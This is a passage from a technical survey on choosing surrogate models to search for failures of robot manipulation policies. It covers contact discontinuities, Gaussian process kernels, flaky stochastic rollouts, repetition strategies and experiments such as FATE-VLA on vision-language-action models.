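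According to *Towards a Framework for Changing-Contact Robot Manipulation* (2021), the dynamics of changing-contact tasks are discontinuous where contact begins or ends and continuous everywhere else. The safety margin therefore often consists of smooth pieces with jumps between them. A surrogate that handles only smooth functions fails at the jumps, but if it allows for jumps everywhere, it learns too little from the smooth pieces.

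### Breaks that come from the score

The formula for the margin can add kinks even when the physics is smooth. In the cup-and-vase example, the margin of the whole rollout is the smaller of the clearance margin and the placement margin. Suppose the placement margin stays at 2.5 cm while the tester moves the vase closer, so that the clearance margin falls from 4 cm to 1 cm. The overall margin stays at 2.5 cm until the clearance margin drops below that value, then falls with it. The overall margin doesn't jump, because the minimum or maximum of continuous functions is continuous, but a very smooth GP will round off the kink.

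Some scores also stay flat until contact. If the margin is the height the robot lifted the cup minus a required 10 cm, every missed grasp scores −10 cm, whether the gripper missed by 1 mm or by 20 cm. Scoring every success as +1 is just as flat, because a lift in which the cup nearly slipped scores the same as a secure one. Ramezani and colleagues note that plain Bayesian optimization has difficulty learning anything credible when the margin jumps or stays constant over large regions.

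### A confident prediction that is wrong

Let the margin be +1 if the gripper holds the cup and −1 if the cup falls. The tester has run one rollout, at a friction of 0.41, and it succeeded. The GP has a prior mean of 0, a prior standard deviation of 1, a length scale of 0.2 and no noise. The scenario at 0.39 is 0.02 away, or a tenth of a length scale, so the squared-exponential kernel gives

$$m = e^{-0.1^2/2} = 0.995, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{1-0.995^2} = 0.10$$

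The predicted margin is ten standard deviations above 0, which gives a predicted failure probability of about 10⁻²³. But the cup falls, so the true margin is −1.

The roughest common kernel in the Matérn family, Matérn-1/2, falls off as exp(−distance/ℓ). For the same single success, the predictions at 0.39 are:

| Kernel | Functions it describes | Mean | Standard deviation | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
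| Squared-exponential | Infinitely smooth | 0.995 | 0.10 | 10⁻²³ |
| Matérn-5/2 | Twice differentiable | 0.992 | 0.13 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Matérn-3/2 | Once differentiable | 0.987 | 0.16 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Matérn-1/2 | Continuous but jagged | 0.90 | 0.43 | 2% |

With a Matérn-1/2 kernel, the model still predicts a 98% chance of success. One successful rollout gives no evidence of the jump, so no kernel could predict it, and a rougher kernel only makes the model less certain.

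Now suppose the tester runs the scenario at a friction of 0.39 and observes a margin of −1. The squared-exponential model has to rise from −1 to +1 within a tenth of a length scale, and because it is smooth, it continues that trend on both sides. It predicts a margin of about +12 at a friction of 0.60 and −12 at 0.20, with a standard deviation of only 0.5. The Matérn-1/2 predictions stay between −1 and +1.

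Most software avoids this overshoot by re-estimating the length scale and the noise, but that leads to a different error. *Modular Jump Gaussian Processes* (Flowers, Franck and colleagues, 2025) fits an ordinary GP to 100 points on a sine wave that is shifted up by 10 between *x* = 50 and *x* = 70. The fit smoothed over the jumps, treated the sine wave as noise and overestimated the uncertainty. A kernel that depends only on distance treats the points at 35 and 55 as equally similar to the point at 45, although only 35 is on the same side of the jump at 50.

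The jump also breaks the guarantees from the theory section, which assume that the margin's norm is at most a known number *B*. Under the squared-exponential kernel, any function that rises from −1 at 0.39 to +1 at 0.41 has a norm of at least 20. The minimum grows to 2,000 if the two points are 0.3999 and 0.4001, and no finite *B* is large enough for a true jump.

### What rougher kernels cost

Each rollout provides less information under a rough kernel. One rollout brings the standard deviation down to 0.5 or less for every scenario within 0.107 of it under a squared-exponential kernel, but only within 0.029 under Matérn-1/2. A grid that achieves this everywhere therefore needs nearly four times as many rollouts under Matérn-1/2 for one factor, and about 50 times as many for three. Most of these extra rollouts are unnecessary where the margin is smooth.

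This trade-off may explain why no kernel is clearly better in practice. Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026) report in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* that comparisons of squared-exponential and Matérn kernels on controller tuning have given ambiguous results.

A kernel can also allow sharp changes in one region without shortening the length scale everywhere. *Robust policy search for robot navigation with stochastic meta-policies* (Garcia-Barcos and Martinez-Cantin, 2020) combines a kernel for the whole space with a local one and estimates the local kernel's position from the data. The local kernel adds parameters to estimate from few rollouts. The paper uses this combined kernel to tune robot policies, such as for pushing objects, and not to find failures.

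Another option is to keep the kernel but change which scenarios the search runs. With a fixed kernel, a search guided only by the standard deviation does not concentrate on a jump, even after sampling both sides of it. Jarl, Scragg and Bånkestad (2026), in *Correcting Boundary Bias and Observation Independence in Bayesian Experimental Design*, place more measurements where the predicted mean changes quickly. This improved reconstruction of the function on 16 synthetic and two real-data benchmarks, beyond the gains from a separate correction for oversampling the edges.

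### One Gaussian process per condition

Ghosh and colleagues deal with the kinks from minimum and maximum by never fitting a GP to the combined margin. Their method has four steps:

1. Split the requirement into its separate conditions, such as "reaches the target" and "does not rotate too much".
2. Fit one GP to the margin of each condition.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound for each condition in every candidate scenario.
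4. Combine these bounds with the same minimum and maximum operations as in the requirement, and run the scenario with the lowest result.

They first tested this on a one-variable function, max(sin *w* + 0.65, cos *w* + 0.65), for *w* between 0 and 10. The function is negative on about 1.6% of the range, in a narrow valley around a point where the two curves cross. A smooth GP fitted to the maximum rounds off the bottom of this valley and can predict a positive margin there. With separate GPs, the search converged to the minimum after about five steps in all 15 repeats. With a single GP, it took more than 35 steps, and in five repeats it had not converged after 50.

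The simulated reaching robot from the first section had to reach its target or avoid unnecessary rotation, so its margin is a maximum of two conditions. A single GP found fewer failures there than separate GPs, but more than random sampling. On a simulated car that has to climb out of a valley, with five uncertain quantities and three conditions, separate GPs again found by far the most failures. The single GP found fewer than random sampling for one of two trained controllers and about as many for the other. Ghosh and colleagues explain that the single GP was so far from the true margin that its choices were worse than random ones.

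The method requires one GP per condition, and the tester needs to record each condition's margin separately. It also assumes that each margin is smooth. "The gripper holds the cup" is a single condition whose margin jumps, so splitting the requirement doesn't remove the jump.

### Classifiers and decision trees

A classifier predicts the chance of failure instead of the margin, so it doesn't have to fit the size of a jump in the margin. The logit GP in Bayesian Safety Validation works this way. *ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) fits a pass-or-fail model to simulated pick-and-place runs to draw a failure boundary in friction and mass. *Efficient Evaluation of Multi-Task Robot Policies With Active Experiment Selection* (2025) trains a neural network to predict success probabilities for binary outcomes and a distribution over scores for continuous ones.

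Once the tester has a success and a failure, pass-or-fail results can locate a boundary quickly. If only friction varies and there is a single boundary, each rollout at the midpoint halves the interval that contains the boundary, so seven rollouts shrink an interval of width 1 to less than 0.01. Before the first failure, however, a classifier trained on pass-or-fail results cannot distinguish a secure grip from one that nearly slipped, whereas a numerical margin sometimes can.

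In controller tuning, some runs crash and produce no usable score, so tuning methods often have to combine scores with crash labels. According to Stenger and colleagues, the simplest solution is to give every crashed run a fixed penalty, but this can create an artificial jump at the edge of the crash region. A separate classifier avoids the penalty but has more settings to fit. Some newer GP models combine regression and classification, using the score where there is one and the crash label otherwise.

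Decision trees handle jumps well. A single split at a friction of 0.40 describes the cup example exactly, once there are results on both sides. The random forest in *FATE-VLA* makes no assumption of smoothness. But if the tester also varies the cup's weight, the boundary becomes a sloping line, because heavier cups need more friction. A tree can only approximate that line with a staircase, and each step requires more rollouts. Its prediction is constant within each step, so it gives no direction to search. Stenger and colleagues add that random forests handle categories such as object type without modification and scale better to many variables, and that their performance relative to GPs depends on the problem.

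### Models with built-in jumps

Part-X, described in the theory section, divides the space and fits a GP to each region. Flowers and colleagues instead keep one space and add an input that shows which side of the jump a scenario is on:

1. Sort the observed outputs into two groups, such as margins near +1 and margins near −1, while ignoring where they occurred.
2. Train a classifier to predict the group from the scenario.
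3. Add the predicted probability *p*(*x*) to the GP's inputs, and fit the GP to *x* and *p*(*x*) together.

Suppose the classifier gives the cup a 95% chance of being in the upper group at 0.41 and a 5% chance at 0.39. If *p* also has a length scale of 0.2, the two scenarios are 4.5 length scales apart instead of 0.1. Their correlation falls from 0.995 to about 0.00004, so the success at 0.41 has almost no effect on the GP's prediction at 0.39. Flowers and colleagues combine *p* with local GPs, which use only the nearest results, and fit their sine-wave example almost perfectly.

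The method needs results from both sides of the jump, and it assumes exactly two output levels. A manipulation task may have more, such as one each for a missed grasp, a dropped cup and a collision. Some robots' logs could be used to group rollouts by level directly. The policy in *From a Single Demonstration to a General Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) moves to the next step when it detects an expected change in contact, so its log shows where a rollout departed from the plan.

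Local models without the extra input also fit poorly near a jump, because the nearest results may come from the other side. The trust regions in the benchmark section have the same weakness. In one example by Flowers and colleagues, the local GP had to use 13 neighbours instead of 50 to stay on one side. *Mind the Jumps* (2025) keeps the larger neighbourhood but lets a limited number of results have their own offsets, so that a few from across the jump don't distort the fit. Deep GPs stretch and compress the input space before applying an ordinary kernel. They suit functions that are flat in one place and steep in another, but a continuous stretch can't reproduce a true jump, and deep GPs take much more computation to fit.

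Neural networks can describe a jump but don't automatically learn one from sparse data. Parmar and colleagues point out that the usual training methods tend to select the smoothest function that fits. They trained 100 networks to predict the velocity of a mass falling onto soft ground, and another 100 for ground 25 times as stiff. On the stiff ground, the squared error was about five times as large and the variance between networks about four times as large. Disagreement within an ensemble can therefore show that a region is difficult but still understate the error, though these networks predicted motion rather than safety margins.

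*Generative Bayesian Computation as a Scalable Alternative to Gaussian Process Surrogates* (Polson and Sokolov, 2026) trains a network to predict every quantile of the output, so it can represent two separate likely outcomes near a jump. On benchmarks with jumps, the network improved on GP-based methods by 11% to 26% in a score that covers both accuracy and uncertainty. With an added input like the one Flowers's group used, it did up to 46% better than their method on two-variable problems. The gains depended on the training settings, since the defaults made the score three to four times worse on two jump problems. GPs did better on smooth functions. The smallest training set had 133 points, which is already a lot to collect on a physical robot.

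### Margins that change before the failure

The tester can also replace the margin with a continuous one. In the cup example, the simulator can compute how much weight friction could carry, so the margin can be the spare holding force, 10μ − 4 newtons. This margin falls continuously from +0.1 N at a friction coefficient of 0.41 to −0.1 N at 0.39. Given the same single success and a prior standard deviation of 1 N, the same squared-exponential GP predicts a margin of 0.0995 N at 0.39, with a standard deviation of 0.0998 N, which gives a 16% chance of failure. With the +1 or −1 score, the predicted chance was 10⁻²³ with the same kernel and 2% with the roughest one.

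Force doesn't measure how close a gripper came to a cup it missed, so the margin also needs a distance that changes before contact. *Video2STL* (2026) uses a model to write temporal-logic formulas for robot tasks from demonstrations. For pushing a cube, one formula requires the gripper to come near the cube and engage it within a set time, and another requires the cube to move towards its goal and arrive. The paper uses these formulas as training rewards, but a tester could use the distances in them as margins.

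Liao and colleagues graded real rollouts in steps. For picking up a block, the robot scored 0.5 for coming within 10 cm, 1.0 for coming within 5 cm, 1.5 for touching the block and 2.0 for grasping it. The partial scores distinguish a near miss from a complete miss, but the score still jumps at each step and every success gets the same score.

Denser margins take more work to design and may require force or touch sensors on a real robot. They can also mislead the search, for example if the gripper presses hard on the cup's rim without grasping it, so the tester still has to judge whether a rollout failed by its actual outcome.

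Simulated contact may make discontinuous margins look easier to model than they are. Parmar and colleagues found that with a stiffness close to the default of the physics simulator MuJoCo, a 10 cm cube sank about 12 mm into the ground on impact. Real hard objects deform far less. Margins can therefore change more gradually in such a simulator than on the robot, and a surrogate that fits the simulated results well may do worse on hardware.

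### Few comparisons use contact tasks

Very few experiments compare surrogates on tasks with contact, and the ones below do not count failures. The closest is by Liao and colleagues, who compared a GP, a mixture density network and a deep ensemble on three real tasks: picking up a block, setting a cup upright and putting a block in a pot. The ranking depended on whether they measured the error of the mean prediction or the quality of the whole predicted distribution. Considering both, they preferred the deep ensemble with a rule that runs scenarios where its networks' predictions differ. Prediction errors levelled off above zero for every method. Liao and colleagues suggest imperfect models, limited data and noise as causes, but did not test whether discontinuities contributed.

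*Bayesian Optimization on Function Spaces via Sparse RKHS Manifolds* (2026) includes two simulated tasks in which contact makes the objective discontinuous. In one, an arm must turn a pinwheel to a target angle, and in the other, a one-legged robot must jump as high as possible. The experiments compare ways of tuning a policy, so they measure how quickly performance improves rather than how many failures a search finds.

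Stenger and colleagues reviewed 110 studies that tuned controllers on hardware, and 109 of them used GPs. They state that exhaustive comparisons with other surrogates on control and robotics problems are lacking. The popularity of GPs in robotics is therefore not evidence that they handle contact best. In materials science, where more comparisons exist, the results are mixed. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026) describes a comparison in which neural-network ensembles sometimes improved faster at first, but well-tuned GPs could reach the best final values.

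### When a poor fit is good enough

A search only needs its surrogate to rank dangerous scenarios ahead of safe ones, and a surrogate can do that even when its margin predictions have large errors. The cup example supports this as long as the failure region is wide. If friction ranges from 0.1 to 0.9 and the first rollout is a success at 0.41, a search using the lower confidence bound with a weight of 2 next runs the most distant scenario, 0.9, which passes, and then 0.1, which fails. It finds a failure on the third rollout, although the surrogate's prediction at 0.39 was 20 standard deviations from the truth. But random sampling would do nearly as well here, needing 2.7 rollouts on average, because the cup falls in 37.5% of scenarios.

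The argument fails if the failure region is narrow. Suppose another policy fails only between 0.37 and 0.40. After the success at 0.41, the lower confidence bound is 0.74 in the middle of this band and below −1.6 at both ends of the range. The search therefore explores the larger gaps before this band, and every success nearby makes the band look safer. Random sampling would hit it in 3.75% of rollouts, or about once in 27.

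In experiments by Ghosh and colleagues, a single GP beat random sampling on the reaching robot but not on one of the car controllers. Neither task involves grasping, so these results do not show how often a poorly fitted surrogate ranks contact failures correctly.

A tester can limit the damage from a wrong surrogate by choosing some scenarios at random. Garcia-Barcos and Martinez-Cantin pick candidates randomly, guided by the acquisition function, instead of always taking the best-scoring one, because always following a wrong model can prevent the search from converging. Reserving a fixed share of the budget for purely random rollouts is simpler. With 40 random rollouts out of 200, the chance of hitting the narrow band at least once is 78%, however wrong the surrogate is.

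## Policies whose outcome varies between repeated rollouts

In the cup example above, whether the cup falls depends only on friction, so repeating a rollout always gives the same result. But many learned policies succeed in a scenario once and fail the next time. A single failure among successes in nearby scenarios could then be due to a narrow failure region or to chance, and the tester has to repeat the scenario to tell which.

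### Where the variation comes from

Many policies choose their actions partly at random. Diffusion and flow-matching policies both start with random numbers. A diffusion policy removes noise from them step by step until they form a sequence of actions, while a flow-matching policy moves them along a learned path to such a sequence. Policies built like language models compute a probability for each possible action and may sample from those probabilities. A robot arm may therefore pass a vase on the left in one rollout and on the right in the next, even if the camera image is the same.

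The tester can remove this variation by fixing the random seed, the number that determines all the random draws. This makes a failure reproducible, which helps with debugging. But the policy might almost always succeed in the same scenario with other seeds.

Sensor noise also differs between rollouts, and some simulators imitate it. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, in *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, call this intentional nondeterminism, which a seed can control. Unintentional nondeterminism is harder to remove. For example, a simulator that runs calculations in parallel may finish them in a different order each time, which can change the rounding errors. Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026), in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, name two other causes, variation in a neural network's response time and delays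 in messages between a robot's software components.

Testers of driving software ran into this problem early. *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection* (2021) reports that many failures found by a guided search could not be fully reproduced with identical inputs. Osikowicz and colleagues later ran 220 scenarios ten times each in the driving simulator CARLA. No scenario repeated exactly, and 217 diverged within the first three observations, which suggests the cause is how the simulator sets up the scene. In 96 scenarios (44%), the number of safety violations changed between runs. In one of these, another car cut in from ahead in some runs, causing a severe collision, and from behind in others, causing a milder one from which the tested car recovered. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator with a different driving system, only 3 of 1,000 scenarios changed between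 runs.

### How much robot policies vary

*Understanding the Impact of Geometric Foundation Models on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) isolates the randomness of the policy itself. GR00T-N1.5, a vision-language-action model that generates actions by diffusion, had to move objects from a cabinet to a counter in five fixed simulated scenes, with only the noise in its actions changing. With ten rollouts per scene, success rates ranged from 12% to 28% across ten repeats of the experiment. With 100 rollouts per scene, the range narrowed to 19.6% to 22.6%.

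If each of *n* independent rollouts fails with probability *p*, the observed failure rate has a standard error of

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The same formula applies to success rates. An earlier checkpoint of the policy succeeded in 38% of rollouts on average, so 50 rollouts should give a standard error of 6.9 percentage points, but the measured standard deviation was only 2.2 points. The likely explanation is that the formula assumes the same *p* for every rollout, whereas the policy almost always succeeded in some scenes and almost always failed in others. For example, two scenes of the first kind and three of the second would give a success rate just under 40% with little variation. Such differences matter for a failure search, which can beat random sampling only if some scenarios are more likely to fail than others.

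Benchmark scores can also change between repeated runs. Rasouli, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments*, reran the winning policy of a household-task competition with its published weights and seeds. On three of the 50 tasks, the scores differed from the official ones by more than 27%. Each task has only ten trials, so three trials going from complete success to complete failure would lower its score by 30 percentage points. Rasouli and colleagues suspect that small differences in how the simulator renders the scene caused the changes, but did not test this.

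Repeats are rare on physical robots because they take a long time. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026) compares seven models on a real arm and runs each variant of each task once per model. Even this took more than 800 rollouts of 90 seconds each, or over 20 hours of robot time. Running each variant ten times per model would take more than 200 hours.

### What the search should look for

When the outcome varies, a scenario has a whole distribution of margins, and the tester has to decide which feature of it to search for. Three candidates are the expected margin, the probability of failure and a low quantile. The 5% quantile, for example, is the margin that the worst 5% of rollouts reach or fall below. Suppose the robot places a cup in three scenarios, with margins in centimetres:

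| Scenario | Possible margins | Expected margin | Probability of failure | 5% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow gap | always 0.2 | **0.2** | 0% | 0.2 |
| Slippery cup | 2 (80% of rollouts) or −0.5 (20%) | 1.5 | **20%** | −0.5 |
| Unstable vase | 3 (94%) or −4 (6%) | 2.58 | 6% | **−4** |

The worst scenario, shown in bold, is different for each target. The narrow gap has the lowest expected margin, although the robot never fails there. The slippery cup has the highest probability of failure, and the lowest 5% quantile belongs to the unstable vase, where failures are rarer but worse. At the 10% quantile, the slippery cup would be worst instead, because the vase fails in only 6% of rollouts.

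An ordinary GP with noise estimates the expected margin, so a search that uses its mean would favour the narrow gap. The probability of failure is a better target for most testers, and estimating it requires only pass-or-fail results. A low quantile of the margin is useful when the severity of a failure matters, but estimating it takes many repeats. If an outcome occurs in 5% of rollouts, it takes 59 repeats to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

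### Failures that don't recur

If a policy fails 10% of the time in each of 200 scenarios, one rollout per scenario will produce about 20 failures. Rerunning those 20 scenarios will produce only about two more. The first 20 failures were real, but the scenarios where they happened, including the two where the policy failed twice, are no more dangerous than the other 180.

Now suppose ten of the 200 scenarios fail 90% of the time and the other 190 still fail 10% of the time. The first round gives 9 + 19 = 28 failures on average. If the tester reruns only the scenarios that have failed every time so far, the averages are:

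| Round | Total rollouts | Scenarios that failed every time | Those with a 90% failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rollout in each scenario | 200 | 28 | 9 (32%) |
| Rerun the 28 | 228 | 10 | 8.1 (81%) |
| Rerun the 10 | 238 | 7.5 | 7.3 (97%) |

After the first round, two thirds of the failures come from ordinary scenarios. Another 38 rollouts remove nearly all of these ordinary scenarios, but also remove about two of the nine dangerous scenarios that failed in the first round.

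A search for the lowest observed margin has the same problem. Suppose all 200 scenarios have an expected margin of 1 cm, and single rollouts vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.5 cm. The lowest of 200 normally distributed results lies about 2.75 standard deviations below the mean on average, at −0.37 cm. The tester would report the scenario that produced it as the worst, yet that scenario's next rollout has an expected margin of 1 cm and only a 2.3% chance of failing. The more scenarios the search tries, the lower this minimum gets, even if no scenario is worse than any other.

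When a rollout's result is due to chance, a guided search can compound the error by spending its next rollouts close to that result. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) warns that a search that evaluates each test in only one simulator may evolve flaky tests, which pass on some runs and fail on others, and that few remedies exist beyond discarding them.

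Discarding flaky tests, whose results vary between repeated runs, can hide real problems. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, watched videos of 40 flaky driving tests, each run ten times. Only one test showed something physically impossible, the streets disappearing from under the car. The others showed unstable control or small, plausible differences in driving, which may point to real faults.

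### Adding noise to the surrogate

A GP without a noise term treats every result as exact. After the rollout above, it would predict with no uncertainty that the margin for that scenario is −0.37 cm. If the tester repeated the scenario, the standard formulas would fail because two identical scenarios make the matrix **K** impossible to invert.

The noise variance σₙ² in the GP formulas solves both problems. Suppose the surrogate starts from a mean of 1 cm and assumes that expected margins differ between scenarios with a standard deviation *s*. If the tester runs one scenario *n* times and gets an average margin of ȳ, and no other scenario is close enough to matter, the prediction is

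$$m = 1+\frac{s^2}{s^2+\sigma_n^2/n}\,(\bar y-1)$$

With *s* and σₙ both 0.5 cm, a margin of −0.37 cm in the first rollout gives a predicted margin of about 0.3 cm. If the second rollout has a margin of 1.2 cm, the prediction rises to about 0.6 cm.

The acquisition function also has to match the search target, whether that is a negative expected margin or a failed rollout. After the first rollout, the scenario has a 19% chance of having a negative expected margin but a 30% chance of failing on its next rollout, because that rollout has its own noise. For expected improvement, it is safer to measure from the lowest predicted mean than from the lowest observed margin, because a single noisy result can fall below every scenario's expected margin.

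Using a single noise level means assuming that all scenarios vary equally. A robot with a firm grip may get nearly the same margin every time, while one with a weak grip sometimes drops the cup. Binois, Huang and colleagues (2017), in *Replication or exploration?*, let the noise variance *r*(*x*) change from one scenario to another and estimate it along with the margin. Repeating a scenario helps because the results then differ only through noise. It also saves computing time, because the GP can replace the *a* results from one scenario with their average, with noise variance *r*(*x*)/*a*, and make the same predictions. With 200 rollouts spread over 50 scenarios, the matrix has 50 rows instead of 200, so the slowest step takes about a 64th of the time.

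Normally distributed noise still describes the slippery cup poorly, since its margin is either 2 or −0.5 cm. A binomial model uses only the number of failures *k* in *n* rollouts:

$$P(k\mid x)=\binom{n}{k}\,p(x)^k\,(1-p(x))^{n-k}, \qquad p(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-g(x)}}$$

Here *g*(*x*) is a GP that can take any value, and the second formula turns it into a failure probability. Ten failures in ten rollouts are then much stronger evidence than one failure in one rollout. But the GP no longer has an exact update formula, so the software has to approximate the update.

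Bayesian Safety Validation avoids this approximation by converting the results before fitting, but with ε = 0.01 it treats a single failure like a measured failure probability of 99%. Even so, when Moss and colleagues tested it on their randomly behaving agent, 41% of its rollouts failed in the more common of two failure cases, compared with 15% under random sampling. These percentages count failed rollouts, so they don't measure how many scenarios would fail again if repeated.

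### Whether to repeat a scenario or try a new one

Every repeat uses a rollout that could have tested a new scenario. The example with two kinds of scenario shows when a repeat is worth it. The odds that an untested scenario is dangerous are 10 to 190, or 1 to 19. A dangerous scenario is nine times as likely to fail as an ordinary one and one-ninth as likely to pass, so each failure multiplies the odds by 9 and each pass divides them by 9. One failure raises the probability that the scenario is dangerous from 5% to 32%, two raise it to 81% and three to 97%. A pass after the first failure returns the probability to 5%.

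This suggests a simple rule. Run each new scenario once, and move on if it passes. If it fails, repeat it until it passes, in which case drop it, or until it has failed three times in a row, in which case report it. With about 240 rollouts and the same mix of scenarios, three plans compare as follows:

| Plan | Scenarios tried | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Run each scenario once | 240 | 34 failures, 11 of them in dangerous scenarios |
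| Run each scenario ten times | 24 | 1.2 dangerous scenarios, almost always identified |
| Repeat only after a failure | 200 | 7.5 reported scenarios, 7.3 of them dangerous |

The rule works well here because the two kinds of scenario are so different. If dangerous scenarios failed 60% of the time and ordinary ones 40%, each failure would multiply the odds by only 1.5. Reaching 95% certainty would take 15 more failures than passes, or about 75 rollouts of a dangerous scenario. If dangerous scenarios failed only 10% of the time, dropping each scenario after one pass would discard most of the dangerous ones. A dangerous scenario would still pass ten times in a row 35% of the time.

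When the tester needs the failure probability *p* itself, the number of repeats depends on the standard error required. At *p* = 50%, the standard error is 22 percentage points after five rollouts, 11 after 20 and 5 after 100. The tester can stop once the estimate is more than two standard errors from the level that matters, such as 50%. This stopping rule needs a minimum number of repeats, because if the first rollout fails, the estimate of *p* is 100% and its calculated standard error is zero.

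Where the failure probability changes smoothly between scenarios, a rollout in a neighbouring scenario gives the surrogate almost as much information as an exact repeat, and it also tests a new scenario. Near a possible jump in the failure probability, an exact repeat is better, because a different result in a neighbouring scenario could come from either the jump or chance.

At each step, Binois and colleagues' method picks the rollout that most reduces the GP's average uncertainty over the whole space, whether that rollout repeats an old scenario or tries a new one. It also looks ahead, because a new scenario tried now can be repeated later. It favours repeats more as the noise grows. The criterion is designed for accurate prediction everywhere, so a failure search would have to replace it with one that favours dangerous scenarios.

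### Counting reruns in the budget

Amini and colleagues compared two versions of random search, one that ran each test once and one that ran each test ten times and kept the lowest margin. In the simulator BeamNG, the ten-run version found 669 tests in which the car left its lane, and the single-run version found 240. But the ten-run version used 10,000 simulations, while the single-run version used 1,000. Per 1,000 simulations, running new tests therefore found about 3.6 times as many failing tests as rerunning did (240 compared with 67). The number of flaky tests for this requirement was also 669, which suggests that every test that failed at least once also passed at least once.

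To save simulations, Amini and colleagues trained classifiers to predict after each run whether a test was flaky, and repeated only the tests predicted to be flaky. This cut the number of simulations from 10,000 to between 3,631 and 4,420, depending on the system. However, the training data came from running 1,000 tests ten times each, which took more simulations than the classifiers saved in one campaign. The method also kept the lowest margin from each set of reruns, so it favored margins that were low by chance. Recording how many times each test failed would avoid that.

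After a failure has recurred, the tester can try to make it easier to reproduce. Valle and colleagues adapt delta debugging, which removes parts of a failing test and keeps each shorter version that still fails. If the failure occurs only half the time, a single rollout would wrongly reject half of the valid cuts. With five rollouts, the chance of never seeing the failure is about 3%. Their basic method therefore runs each shortened test several times and checks statistically that it still causes the same kind of failure. A faster variant accepts promising cuts provisionally and runs the full set of repeats only when needed.

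On an elevator control system and a simulated mobile robot, the shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals, because the removed parts had added random variation. For a robot arm, the equivalent would be removing objects from a cluttered table until only those that cause the collision remain.

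## Simulation experiments on learned robot policies

The comparison closest to today's robot policies uses a random forest instead of a GP. In the robot simulator SimplerEnv, Kanwal and colleagues used FATE-VLA to test four vision-language-action models (VLAs): OpenVLA, π0, GR00T N1.6 and EO-1. The task was always to pick up a single object, and a rollout failed unless the arm grasped the object and lifted it. The search varied which of seven objects (such as an apple, a spoon or a drinks can) was on the table, along with its position and orientation. The models had done best on this task in earlier studies, so failures should be relatively hard to find. Kanwal's group ran each search ten times, with 200 rollouts each time.

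### How FATE-VLA chooses a scene

The search begins without a surrogate. It generates a set of random scenes and runs the one furthest from all scenes already run, a method called adaptive random testing. Once it has seen at least one success and one failure, it fits a random forest of 150 trees to the results, and it refits the forest after every rollout. From then on, some of the candidates lie close to earlier failures, and each candidate gets the score

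$$\text{score}(x)=\alpha\,p_{\text{fail}}(x)+(1-\alpha)\,d(x), \qquad \alpha=\min\left(0.85,\ \frac{i}{N}\right)$$

Here *p*_fail is the forest's predicted failure probability, and *d* is the distance to the nearest scene already run, rescaled to between 0 and 1. The rollout number is *i*, and the budget *N* is 200.

Suppose one candidate scene is near a known failure, with *p*_fail = 0.9 and *d* = 0.2, and another is unfamiliar, with *p*_fail = 0.4 and *d* = 1. At rollout 50, α is 0.25 and the scores are 0.375 and 0.85, so the search runs the unfamiliar scene. At rollout 150, α is 0.75 and the scores are 0.725 and 0.55, so it runs the scene near the failure. The scene near the failure starts to score higher at about rollout 123.

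Kanwal and colleagues also tried three simpler ways of combining distance with a forest or a single decision tree. One of them, called the sorted forest below, runs the most distant candidate that the forest predicts will fail. The table gives the median failure rates:

| Model | Random | Distance only | Mixed score | Sorted forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EO-1 | 36.7% | 38.0% | 59.6% | 60.0% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 35.6% | 36.5% | 62.8% | 65.3% |
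| π0 | 54.0% | 55.5% | 73.7% | 68.8% |
| OpenVLA | 95.3% | 95.7% | 97.5% | 97.0% |

For GR00T N1.6, 200 random rollouts produced about 71 failures, while 200 chosen with the sorted forest produced about 131. OpenVLA failed almost everywhere, so there was no room to improve on random selection. Choosing distant scenes without a forest added at most 1.5 percentage points, so nearly all of the gain came from the forest's predictions. The paper's headline figures use the best variant for each model, but the mixed score is never more than 2.5 points behind the best.

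### More failures in mostly the same places

The number of different failures rose much less. Kanwal and colleagues divided the reachable positions into regions and measured the share with at least one failed rollout. Compared with random sampling, the best variant for each model raised this share by 1.4 percentage points for EO-1, 4.8 for GR00T N1.6, 5.3 for π0 and 6.9 for OpenVLA. With the mixed score, the gains for EO-1 and π0 were only 0.3 and 0.6 points.

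Coverage had little room to rise. For GR00T N1.6, random rollouts visited about 86% of the regions, and their failures alone covered 78%. The sorted forest found 83% more failures, which raised coverage to 83%. The regions are too coarse to show whether the extra failures were new in other ways, such as a different kind of bad grasp.

On GR00T N1.6, random sampling found failures for 95.7% of the objects and the mixed score for 97.1%, but the sorted forest for only 84.8%. The sorted forest evidently concentrated on the objects that were hardest for the policy.

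It is therefore unclear how much the forest learned beyond which objects are hard. Suppose a policy always fails on two of the seven objects and fails 10% of the time on the other five. Random sampling would then have a failure rate of 36%, close to the rate for GR00T N1.6, and a search that tested only the two hard objects would reach 100% without learning anything about positions. The experiment did not include a baseline that keeps a running failure rate for each object, which would measure this effect.

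The experiment also leaves open how a GP would do on the same scenes, and whether the gains carry over to longer tasks or more objects. The ten repeats show that the search works reliably, but not that individual failures would recur if the tester reran the same scene.

### Surrogates trained on the policy's own training log

FATE-VLA starts each search with no data. A policy trained by reinforcement learning offers a head start, because during training it attempts thousands of varied scenarios and the log records which ones it failed. Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, used this log to train a surrogate before the first test. Their tool, Indago, works as follows:

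1. Train a neural network on the log to predict whether the policy will fail in a given scenario.
2. Start from a scenario that the policy failed during training, or from a random one.
3. Change the scenario step by step to raise the predicted chance of failure. A hill climber follows the best small change each time, and a genetic algorithm combines and alters a whole population of scenarios.
4. Run only the resulting scenario in the simulator.

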